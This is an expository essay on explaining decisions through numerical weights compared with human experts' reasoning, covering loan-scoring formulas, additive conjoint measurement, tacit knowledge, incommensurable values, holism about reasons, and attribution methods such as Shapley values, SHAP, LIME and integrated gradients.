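# Explaining decisions by numerical weights, compared with the reasoning of human experts

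## Two ways to explain a decision

People usually explain a decision by giving reasons in words. When a computer model scores loan applicants, patients or defendants, its scores can also be explained by listing the information it used, with a number for how much each item counted. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of explanation since the 1950s, when they began to fit statistical formulas to clinicians' judgments. Lawyers and computer scientists began making the comparison too as models came to influence who gets credit, bail or a job.

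Take a single loan. An officer reads the application, approves it and explains: "a steady applicant; the debt did not worry me". A scoring model approves the same application with a formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings − 0.4 × debt

The model approves anyone whose score is above zero. Income, savings and debt are factors, meaning pieces of information that bear on the decision. Each enters the formula as a distance from the average applicant, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely applicants differ), because the figures are hard to compare without a common scale. In his 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compares a graduate applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to another with 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a strength on one measure should make up for a weakness on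 the other, but it is hard to say by how much.

The loan applicant earns more than average, has saved less, and owes somewhat less:

| Factor | Applicant's value | Decision weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Savings | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

The total is above zero, so the model approves. A reader can also use the table later to work out the result for other inputs. If the applicant's debt had been one standard deviation higher, at +0.5, the score would have been exactly zero and the model would have refused. The officer could only guess how much debt would have changed the decision.

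### The claim and its four parts

This section examines the claim that a model's decision can in principle be written out as numerical weights, while experts usually cannot do the same for their own decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) defend a version of this claim for discrimination law in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that human choice lies in a "haze of ambiguity" because people hide their reasons and often do not know them. With an algorithm, a court can ask how the decision would have differed if one feature of the applicant had been different. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 permits exact tests that human judgments rarely allow.

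Many people hold the reverse view. Legge (2026), introducing research at Stanford's business school, writes that people can explain their thinking when asked and that AI mostly cannot. *Beyond Explanation* grants part of this, since lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the claim combines four statements that can be true or false separately: that a formula exists, that somebody knows it, that a person can understand it, and that it gives the reasons for the decision.

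Some formula always exists for the decisions of a computer program, because the program is itself a formula, however long. Requiring the formula to have one fixed weight per factor, as the loan formula does, is a far stronger condition. Formulas can also describe some human decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of them, the trees reproduced at least 85% of decisions, after the researchers set aside the cases that no good tree could predict.

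Who knows a formula depends partly on who owns it. A bank can know its scoring rule exactly while the applicant knows nothing about it. Manchanda and colleagues therefore count both proprietary formulas and complicated ones as "black boxes". They call a formula "interpretable" only if people can see its actual factors and weights.

The loan formula is a sum of three terms, so anyone can work through it by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour algorithms, argue that it is mathematically impossible to tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. That is true of programs in general, but not of a formula this simple. They propose examining the data behind the algorithm and probing its outputs. By probing, people can answer a precise question about one applicant without understanding the whole algorithm.

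Reasons are the hardest part of a decision to explain. The table shows what produced the score of 0.4, but not why the weight on debt is −0.4 rather than −0.2. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", a separate algorithm that uses past data to build the screener that does best on some objective. The weight comes from the trainer, its data and whoever chose the objective. A formula fitted to a loan officer's decisions has a further weakness, because it could predict the officer's approvals very well without showing why the officer made them. Paul Hoffman, whose work Dawes recounts, called such a formula "paramorphic" because it simulates the judge's conclusions, although the judge doesn't reach them by computing a weighted average.

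### Neural networks and language models

Most of the models now in dispute are neural networks, which work very differently from the loan formula. A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces a negative total with zero. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the figures in a loan file or the pixels of a photograph, and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones. Training sets the multipliers automatically. It starts with random values and adjusts them slightly, over a very large number of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The resulting numbers are the network's parameters.

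A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of parameters or more, that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Given a loan file in plain text, such a model can return "approve" and a paragraph of reasons. It generates both token by token, and the paragraph is not a record of the calculation that produced the verdict.

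### Three different things called weights

People who work on machine learning call a network's parameters its weights, but these differ from the 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 in the loan formula. Those are decision weights, and each measures how far a given change in one factor moves the decision. A parameter by itself does not measure this. Suppose that one unit in a network subtracts savings from debt and replaces a negative result with zero. For the applicant above, with debt of −0.5 and savings of −1, the unit outputs 0.5, and any further debt raises its output by the same amount. For an applicant with the same debt but savings of +1, the unit outputs zero, and a little more debt does not change that, even though the parameter on debt is the same. A large network combines a huge number of such units, and past the first layer their inputs are no longer factors like debt or income.

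An attribution is a number that gives a factor's share of one particular output. In the loan example, the attribution of debt is +0.2 when measured against the average applicant as the baseline, or reference case. This attribution is positive even though the decision weight of debt is negative, because debt counts against applicants and this applicant had less debt than average. Someone told only "debt: +0.2" could easily conclude that more debt improves an applicant's chances.

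An additive formula adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so attributions follow directly from the weights. For more complicated models, software has to estimate the attributions from the model's behaviour. Barking Iguana, a practitioner's blog, describes such an estimate as "a model of the model" and warns that a poor approximation produces a wrong reason stated with confidence.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

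A decision weight can measure either how strongly a factor predicts an outcome, such as repayment, or how much the decision-maker cares about an outcome. Choosing an action under uncertainty requires both, as *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) shows with the example of a loan.

Let p be the probability that the customer repays. The bank gains α if the customer repays, loses β if the customer defaults, and can earn γ by putting the money elsewhere. The expected profit from lending is pα − (1 − p)β. Lending beats the alternative when that exceeds γ, which rearranges to:

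approve if p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

With illustrative figures of 1,000 for the gain, 6,000 for the loss and 100 for the alternative, the bank should lend only when the repayment probability p is above 6,100/7,000, or about 0.87. It should therefore refuse an applicant with a probability of 0.80. If a higher interest rate raises the gain to 2,000 without making default more likely, the threshold drops to about 0.76 and the same applicant gets the loan, even though the predicted probability is still 0.80.

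For the same reason, a bare forecast of "will repay", based on a probability above one half, is of little use to this bank. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls the usual cut-off of 0.5 a convention without a clear principle, and cites a cancer guideline that switches from surveillance to preventive treatment at a predicted probability of 0.017. If that cut-off depended only on the harms of the two errors, failing to treat a patient who needed it would count about 58 times as heavily as treating one who did not.

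Economists make the same distinction in different terms. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses "prediction" for estimating the state of the world and "judgment" for working out what each action would be worth in each state. A bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent has to judge how much it would lose by blocking an honest customer or by letting a thief through. The paper's model assumes that only people can exercise judgment, but the paper does not show this.

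The loan formula does not show this distinction. Its three weights might be purely predictive, with the bank's appetite for risk reflected only in the cut-off at zero, or somebody might have raised the weight on debt because defaults are expensive. The officer's remark is no clearer, since "The debt did not worry me" could mean that the debt was small, that debt is a poor predictor of repayment, or that the bank could absorb the loss.

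### What an expert cannot tell

The usual explanation for why an experienced officer does not simply state the weights is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose best-known statement of it, in *The tacit dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already made the argument in an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which starts with the example of cycling. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to tell how, and may even ride perfectly well while holding a mistaken theory of it.

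Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we attend to a whole, such as a face or the act of riding, we rely on many particulars that we do not attend to. These particulars get their meaning from what they contribute to the whole. If we turn our attention to them, we momentarily lose our awareness of the whole, as a batsman who watches his bat misses the ball. Polanyi thinks diagnosis works the same way. Medical students can learn the list of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to recognise the disease only by practising at the bedside.

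"Cannot tell" covers several situations, which affect the contrast with machines differently. The expert may have no access to the process. Polanyi describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. In other cases, the person is well aware of what he perceives but lacks words precise enough to describe it. Any description of a friend's face also fits millions of strangers, and the British police of the time needed a file of 550 facial features to assemble even a rough likeness.

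There may also be no stable process to report. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that Hammond, a psychologist who studied clinicians, thought their judgments were hard to communicate because clinicians let one sign stand in for another as patients differ. A reason that was true for one patient may then not apply to the next. Experts may also simply be inconsistent. By Manchanda and colleagues' measure, the Texan magistrates decided similar cases alike 76% of the time. Some of the apparent inconsistency probably reflects facts missing from the data. When the researchers read the records for a sample of the decisions that no good tree could predict, they traced every one to a recording error, charges in another county or some detail of the case that the database lacked.

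A formula may still exist. Polanyi allows that someone may one day find out how we balance on a bicycle; his point is that we can ride without that knowledge. His examples come mostly from movement and perception, while a loan officer works from a page of figures. In a study of bankruptcy forecasts that Dawes describes, loan officers asked for five particular financial ratios, so they could at least name the factors they wanted. How they combined the ratios is a separate question, and experiments on what experts know about their own weighting address it more directly than Polanyi's examples do.

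### Faithful explanations

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the output. They worry that a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending with a persuasive explanation could mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The scoring model's table of contributions is faithful because the model only adds up those contributions. Nobody can tell from the officer's sentence alone whether it is faithful.

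Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers cannot directly observe a large model's reasoning and have to rely on proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. One proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is practical and fits what most people want from an explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects to all behavioural tests on the ground that they only compare outputs with other outputs and don't examine the process that produces them.

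A formula fitted to the loan officer's past approvals might predict the next hundred very accurately, and so pass the predictive test. It would still be paramorphic in Hoffman's sense. An applicant who asked why the officer turned her down would get a good forecast of the officer's behaviour, but not the officer's reasons.

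## When a choice can be written as a weighted sum

Every program's decisions follow some formula, even if it is only a table with one row for every possible application, and a table of that size explains very little. The loan formula has a much more specific form:

V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an applicant, xᵢ is the applicant's value on factor i, vᵢ converts that value into a score, and wᵢ is the decision weight. The conversion can be a curve, so the first $5,000 of savings can add more than the next $5,000. But the contribution of one factor cannot depend on the value of another.

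The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives the conditions under which such a formula exists. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published theirs in 1964. Krantz and colleagues (1971) wrote the standard treatment, and Keeney and Raiffa (1976) applied the theory to practical decisions. Its only inputs are comparisons, such as answers to "which of these two applicants is better?", so it applies to a loan officer as well as to a program.

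### Preferential independence

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory for decision analysts, begins with two requirements for any numerical ranking. The comparisons must be complete, meaning that any two applicants can be ranked or judged equal. They must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

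An additive formula also requires preferential independence. If two applicants have the same value on some factor, that shared value must not affect which of them ranks higher. Take applicant A, whose income and debt are both one standard deviation above average, and applicant B, who is average on both. Under the loan formula, A leads by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, whatever savings the two have in common. Now imagine a loan officer who thinks that debt is dangerous mainly for people with nothing to fall back on:

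| Savings of both applicants | A's lead under the formula | Officer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| High (+1) | +0.1 | A |
| Low (−1) | +0.1 | B |

No weights or curves can reproduce this officer's choices, because in a sum the applicants' equal savings add the same amount to both totals and so cannot change which one is higher.

The officer is still consistent in that, other things equal, she always prefers more income, more savings and less debt. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this weaker property weak independence. If a ranking of finitely many options is complete, transitive and weakly independent, a formula can represent it. The formula's value rises with the score on each factor, but it may combine the scores in some way other than adding them. So there is a formula for the officer's choices, but it has no fixed weight for debt.

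Even weak independence sometimes fails. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a diner prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the wines can't be ranked without knowing the dish.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem for three or more factors adds two technical conditions. Solvability means that if one level of savings would make an applicant better than a rival and another would make him worse, some level in between would make the two equal. The Archimedean condition excludes infinitely large differences, so a series of equal steps in savings must eventually pass any given level. If solvability holds for every factor and at least three factors affect the ranking, an additive formula exists if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean.

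The proof also gives a way to find the formula. The analyst starts with an applicant who earns $30,000 and has no savings, and counts a rise in income to $40,000 as one unit of value. The analyst then asks the officer how much in savings would make someone on $30,000 as good as someone on $40,000 with none. If she answers $5,000, the next question is what savings would make someone on $30,000 as good as someone on $40,000 with $5,000 saved. If she answers $12,000, the step from $5,000 to $12,000 is worth as much to her as the step from nothing to $5,000. Repeating such questions gives the whole curve for savings, and the same method works for income. Once the analyst has chosen a starting point and a unit, the officer's answers determine the rest of the formula.

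The officer never has to state a weight or say which factor is more important. Someone who cannot report her weights may therefore still have them, in the sense that her comparisons determine them. In practice the procedure is hard to carry out. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that it requires exact judgments of equality between imaginary options, that an error in an early answer carries over into later ones, and that decision analysts seldom seem to use it.

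With only two factors, independence does not guarantee an additive formula. Suppose the officer regards one step up in income as equal to one step up in savings, and two steps up in income as equal to two steps up in savings. The Thomsen condition then requires her to regard two steps up in income and one in savings as equal to one step up in income and two in savings. Every additive formula satisfies this condition, since subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives the third, but a person could accept the first two equalities and reject the last. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used proof-checking software to verify that a version of the condition does not follow from the other axioms of the theory.

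Having three factors removes the need for the extra condition only if the factors are finely graded. Many factors in a loan file, such as whether the applicant has ever defaulted, are not. Gonzales gives an example in which only two factors satisfy solvability, and independence does not guarantee the Thomsen condition.

When every factor is coarse, a ranking can be perfectly orderly and still have no weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct one from two factors with three levels each. If the factors are income and savings, part of the ranking runs as follows:

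- High income with low savings beats middling income with middling savings, which in turn beats low income with high savings.
- Low income with middling savings beats middling income with low savings.
- Middling income with high savings beats high income with middling savings.

Under any additive formula, the first line means that high income plus low savings is worth more than low income plus high savings. Adding the other two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the opposite, so no additive formula fits the full ranking, even though it satisfies independence. No finite list of conditions covers all finite cases, but a computer can easily check whether a particular set of comparisons fits some additive formula. If one formula fits, many others usually do too, with weights that differ by more than a change of units.

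### Weights and their scales

Suppose the bank's computer stores income in thousands of dollars and multiplies it by 0.025. If the bank switches to single dollars, the weight must fall to 0.000025 to keep the scores, and therefore the decisions, the same. The size of a weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the unit.

The same problem affects comparisons between factors. In the loan formula, income has a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation and debt a weight of −0.4, which makes income look more influential. But if a standard deviation is $20,000 for income and $5,000 for debt, an extra $1,000 of income adds 0.025 to the score, while an extra $1,000 of debt subtracts 0.08, about three times as much.

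The claim that debt matters more than income can be true or false only for a stated range of each. If incomes run from $20,000 to $120,000, income can move the score by 2.5. Debts between zero and $20,000 can move it by only 1.6, but debts of up to $50,000 can move it by 4. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake" to set weights by asking people which attribute is more important. An expert who says that debt is the main thing may be thinking of a one-dollar difference, a typical difference or the worst case, and the order of importance can depend on which.

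### The same choices from a different procedure

Even a formula with clearly stated units may not describe how anyone decides. An officer might compare two applicants on three yes/no factors: no past default, a permanent job and home ownership. She looks at past defaults first. If only one applicant has a clean record, she chooses that applicant and reads no further. If they are alike, she compares their jobs, and if they are alike there too, she compares home ownership.

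Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all her choices. An applicant with a clean record and nothing else scores 4, while one with a past default, a permanent job and a home scores 3. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, a job and a home together can never outweigh a clean record, and because 2 is more than 1, a home can never outweigh a job. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would also reproduce her choices, so the ratio of 4 to 2 does not mean that a clean record counts twice as much as a job.

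The formula works by balancing factors against one another, which this officer never does. No one could tell from her choices alone whether she follows the rule or adds up points. Regression models of real experts have the same limitation because they estimate weights from past decisions, and Hoffman called such formulas paramorphic for this reason. But if a program's code adds up the points, the weights describe its procedure as well as its results.

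### The cost of interactions

To describe the officer who worries about debt only when savings are low, the formula needs an interaction, a term whose value depends on two factors together. Adding a multiple of debt × savings would let the effect of debt shrink as savings rise. A formula with enough such terms can fit any pattern of decisions, but the number of terms required grows very quickly as factors are added.

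With 20 yes/no factors, there are 20 terms for single factors, 190 for pairs and 1,140 for triples. Continuing up to the term for all 20 factors, and counting the constant, gives 1,048,576 terms, which is also the number of different applicants that 20 yes/no factors can describe. The full formula therefore has one adjustable number for every possible applicant. This makes it equivalent to a complete table of decisions, so it could reproduce even decisions made by tossing a coin for each applicant.

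Stopping at pairs leaves 210 terms, few enough for an analyst to print out. But debt appears in 20 of them, so there is no longer a single answer to how much it counted. Shapley values, a method of dividing one output among its factors, provide a single answer by using a convention to split the joint terms.

Some interactions disappear under a change of scale. A bank that ranks applicants by income × savings, with both above zero, gets the same order from the logarithm of income plus the logarithm of savings. The interaction remains if the bank needs the number itself, for instance as a probability of repayment, and not only the ranking.

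### Incommensurable values

Some philosophers think that no formula can represent certain choices, because the values involved share no common measure. The word "incommensurable" covers several ideas. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher James Griffin's description of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. The weights 4, 2 and 1 can imitate trumping among yes/no factors, because each factor counts either fully or not at all. No weights can imitate it on a continuous scale, because however heavily a formula weights income, a small enough difference in income will count for less than a large difference in savings.

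Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, called a legal career and a musical career incommensurable in a different sense. Neither value trumps the other, yet the two careers cannot be ranked. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) develops what she calls the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced and Raz also used. In one of her examples, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, yet she does not judge that the more fragrant tea tastes better than the coffee.

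No formula that gives each drink one number can match these judgments. If neither the original tea nor the coffee is better, their numbers must be equal, because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another (Chang 2005, *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*). The improved tea has a higher number than the original tea, so it must also have a higher number than the coffee, which contradicts the last judgment. Interaction terms and context-dependent weights do not help, because they change only how the formula calculates each number.

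One reply is that people in such cases do not know which option is better. If so, a correct formula could exist even though the expert cannot find it. Chang thinks this implausible for the drinks, since a person can normally tell which of two tastes she prefers. She also imagines an appointments committee that reads all the published work of two philosophers, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says the committee's evidence supports that conclusion, so the members are not reporting a lack of evidence. This example is less convincing, since a committee can be thorough and still miss a small difference.

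Chang argues that the options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example assumes that Mozart and Michelangelo are neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. If Talentlessi improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step, she says, could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable", in the way that removing grains one at a time seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chang had anticipated this worry and argues that hard cases are not borderline cases of a vague word. The objection to single-number formulas does not depend on who is right, because it needs only the judgments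 about small improvements.

Numbers can still describe these judgments if each option gets more than one number. Chang discusses the philosopher Joshua Gert's proposal to give each option an interval and count one option as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. With intervals of 4 to 6 for the tea and 3 to 7 for the coffee, the rule correctly leaves the drinks unranked. But if the better tea gets 4.1 to 6.1, its interval overlaps the original tea's, so the rule doesn't rank it above the original.

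Using a range of weights avoids that problem. A legal career might score 1 for salary and 0 for interest, and a career in philosophy 0 for salary and 1 for interest. The weight on salary can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on interest, and one career counts as better only if it wins under every weight in the range. Neither career is then better than the other. If the lawyer's salary score rises to 1.1, the improved legal career beats the original at every weight. It still isn't better than philosophy, because it wins by 0.66 to 0.40 when the weight on salary is 0.6 but loses by 0.44 to 0.60 when the weight is 0.4. These are the judgments in the small-improvement argument. The range also fits a view that Chang associates with the philosopher Isaac Levi, that such cases are unresolved conflicts in which each ranking is admissible. She would reply that a partial ranking does not distinguish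 options on a par from incomparable ones.

An expert who cannot say whether salary should have a weight of 0.45 or 0.55 may be describing her values accurately, because they do not determine an exact weight. A scoring program must use one number, so someone has to choose it, and the formula's exactness comes from that choice. If they choose 0.5, the program will rank some pairs of options that the expert would have left unranked.

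### Holism about reasons

Holism about reasons is the view that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count against it or be irrelevant in another. Its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. Levine's example, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, is pleasure, which is often good but is bad when it comes from watching someone else suffer. Dancy makes a much stronger claim, which Levine quotes: "every consideration is capable of having its practical polarity reversed by changes in context."

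A fixed weight cannot change sign, so holism rules out a plain weighted sum wherever such reversals occur. One reversal is easy to accommodate. Savings normally count in favour of a loan applicant, but savings that he borrowed last week to improve his application count against him. Let "borrowed" be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and replace the savings term with:

0.3 × savings − 0.5 × borrowed × savings

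Each extra unit of genuine savings now adds 0.3, and each extra unit of borrowed savings subtracts 0.2. Interaction terms can therefore account for holism as long as someone can list the circumstances that matter, but they do not answer Dancy's wider claim. The money might also be stolen, frozen by a court or already promised to a hospital, and each exception could have exceptions of its own. A formula with all 1,048,575 terms can represent every reversal among its 20 factors, but it cannot represent a reversal that depends on a factor it leaves out.

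If the weights can vary with context without limit, a weighted sum can fit every possible decision and therefore explains none of them. Any score equals debt multiplied by some number, provided that debt is not zero, and one can call that number "the weight of debt in this context". Context-dependent weights are informative only if someone states the rule by which they change, and such a rule is another way of writing interactions.

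Dancy defends his view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). *Ethics without reasons?* objects that his examples concern "non-ultimate" reasons, and argues that some ultimate reasons never reverse. For example, the fact that an act makes a non-rational being suffer always counts against it. The same reply works for the loan. The officer cares about savings as a sign that the applicant can repay. Borrowed savings are a poor sign of that, but the ability to repay always counts in the applicant's favour.

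Decision analysts do something similar. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many writers blame failures of independence on a poor choice of attributes. If the diner's choices do not fit a sum of dish and wine, the analyst can add a factor for how well the two go together, and the sum may then fit. This often works, but somebody still has to judge how well the wine suits the dish, or whether the savings show an ability to repay, and the weights do not explain that judgment. An expert's skill may lie mostly in such judgments, in which case a short list of well-chosen factors with exact weights would leave out the hardest part of what she does.

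Reversals also affect how well other people can predict a decision. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares someone who acts on principles with someone who assesses reasons afresh in each case. Dancy can answer that predicting either person requires inside knowledge, whether of the first person's principles or of how the second person's assessments usually turn out. The reviewer still finds the first person easier to predict, partly because, for the second, any fact that favors an option in one case might count against it in another. If a lender's formula puts a fixed negative weight on debt, a loan applicant knows that owing less, with everything else unchanged, can never lower his score. A loan officer who weighs reasons as Dancy describes could not promise him that owing less would never hurt his application.

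## Dividing one output among its factors

A formula with interactions has no single weight for debt, but software can still divide one output among its factors. Suppose a neural network gives an applicant a score of 0.9 and the average applicant 0.6. An attribution method splits the difference of 0.3 into parts for income, savings and debt. Most methods make the parts add up to exactly 0.3, even when the network doesn't calculate its score by adding separate contributions from each factor.

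### The Shapley value

The most common way to make the split comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should share what they earn together when each member's usefulness depends on who else is present. His solution is to imagine the members joining one at a time, credit each with the resulting rise in earnings, and average each member's credit over every possible order.

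For a model, the factors take the place of the members. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the factors in the set S are "present". With n factors, the share of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much adding i to S changes the output.

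Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a factor that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game.

The last axiom is the hardest to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without it, a method that split the total equally among the factors that make a difference would also satisfy the axioms.

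### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose a bank looks at two yes/no factors, steady income and low debt, and an applicant has both. The baseline is someone with neither. The bank might use either of two rules:

| Factors present | Approve if income is steady AND debt is low | Approve if income is steady OR debt is low |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income only | 0 | 1 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 1 |
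| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two factors can be added in either order. Under the AND rule, the factor added second gets all the credit, because the first one alone doesn't change the output. Under the OR rule, the factor added first gets all the credit, because adding the second changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 0.5 under both rules.

These numbers are exact, but the applicant cannot tell from "income 0.5, debt 0.5" what would happen if she lost her steady income. The AND rule would refuse her, while the OR rule would still approve her. Treating the shares as decision weights would be worse, because the predicted output after losing one factor would be 0.5, which neither rule ever produces.

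The shares leave out the interaction. The AND rule is income × low debt, and the OR rule is income + low debt − income × low debt. The Shapley value splits the joint term equally, so each factor gets 0 + 0.5 under AND and 1 − 0.5 under OR, which is 0.5 in both cases. Defenders of attribution can reasonably reply that the software should also report the interaction, which is +1 under AND and −1 under OR. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a version of the method for tree-based models that estimates an interaction index. With two factors, reporting the interaction fully restores the difference between the rules. With many factors, the list of pairs becomes very long and still omits interactions among three or more.

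### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

SHAP is the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the model's average prediction as the baseline. For each set of factors, SHAP fixes the applicant's values on those factors and averages the output over values the other factors could take. For a weighted sum of independent factors, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, as in the loan table. For other models, an exact calculation must cover every subset of factors, so the software usually uses a sample.

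LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple formula around one case. It makes variations of the case by removing pieces, such as words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to variations close to the original and keeping only a few factors. The contributions need not add up to the output. Instead of a baseline output, the user chooses what replaces a removed piece (a grey patch in a photograph, for instance) and how quickly distant variations lose importance.

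That second choice changes the weights for the AND and OR rules. If all four combinations count equally, an unpenalised fit gives each factor 0.5 under both rules, and only the constant term differs. If the fit almost ignores the applicant with neither factor, the weights approach 1 each under AND and 0 each under OR. The applicant can learn from those weights what happens if she loses one factor. However, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation for LIME to find if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. The presence or absence of patches also cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

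Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

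The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). The original paper argued that only this method satisfies certain axioms, but other researchers then found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms and shows that, within a class of methods, only this one satisfies each set.

Methods that satisfy good axioms can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. A bank might set one limit from income and another from collateral, then lend the smaller amount. If an applicant's limits are $10,000 from income and $30,000 from collateral, and the baseline is zero for both, she can borrow $10,000. Integrated gradients attribute the whole amount to income, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the straight line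 from the baseline to her limits. The Shapley value attributes $5,000 to each factor, because she could borrow nothing until both limits were above zero. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but the choice is easier when the question is definite. Integrated gradients correctly show the applicant which limit to raise, since more collateral would not help her. The Shapley value is the better guide if she wants to know whether she could have managed without collateral.

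### The choice of baseline

Every attribution method must assume something about what it means for a factor to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the literature that no method avoids such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them.

Some baselines are arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model that has a person's sex as an input and a baseline of all zeros. The attribution for being male is zero if sex is coded one way and −10 if it is coded the other way, although the model is effectively the same. Using the average as the baseline removes this problem. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

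The defenders respond by choosing the baseline to suit the question. In the loan table, the applicant's contributions relative to the average applicant were +0.5 for income, −0.3 for savings and +0.2 for debt. Suppose she asks why she scored lower than a typical successful applicant, whose income and savings are both one standard deviation above average and whose debt is average. Relative to that applicant, her contributions are 0 for income, −0.6 for savings and +0.2 for debt. Both lists are correct, and the second answers her question. Kumar and colleagues cite research that supports this reply, showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They also point out that the average output, SHAP's usual baseline, may not be the output for any actual person.

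Attributions also depend on which output the software explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared attributions for one model's probability, its log-odds (a rescaling of the probability) and its final yes/no decision. They found that the most important factor, and even the sign of an attribution, could differ among the three.

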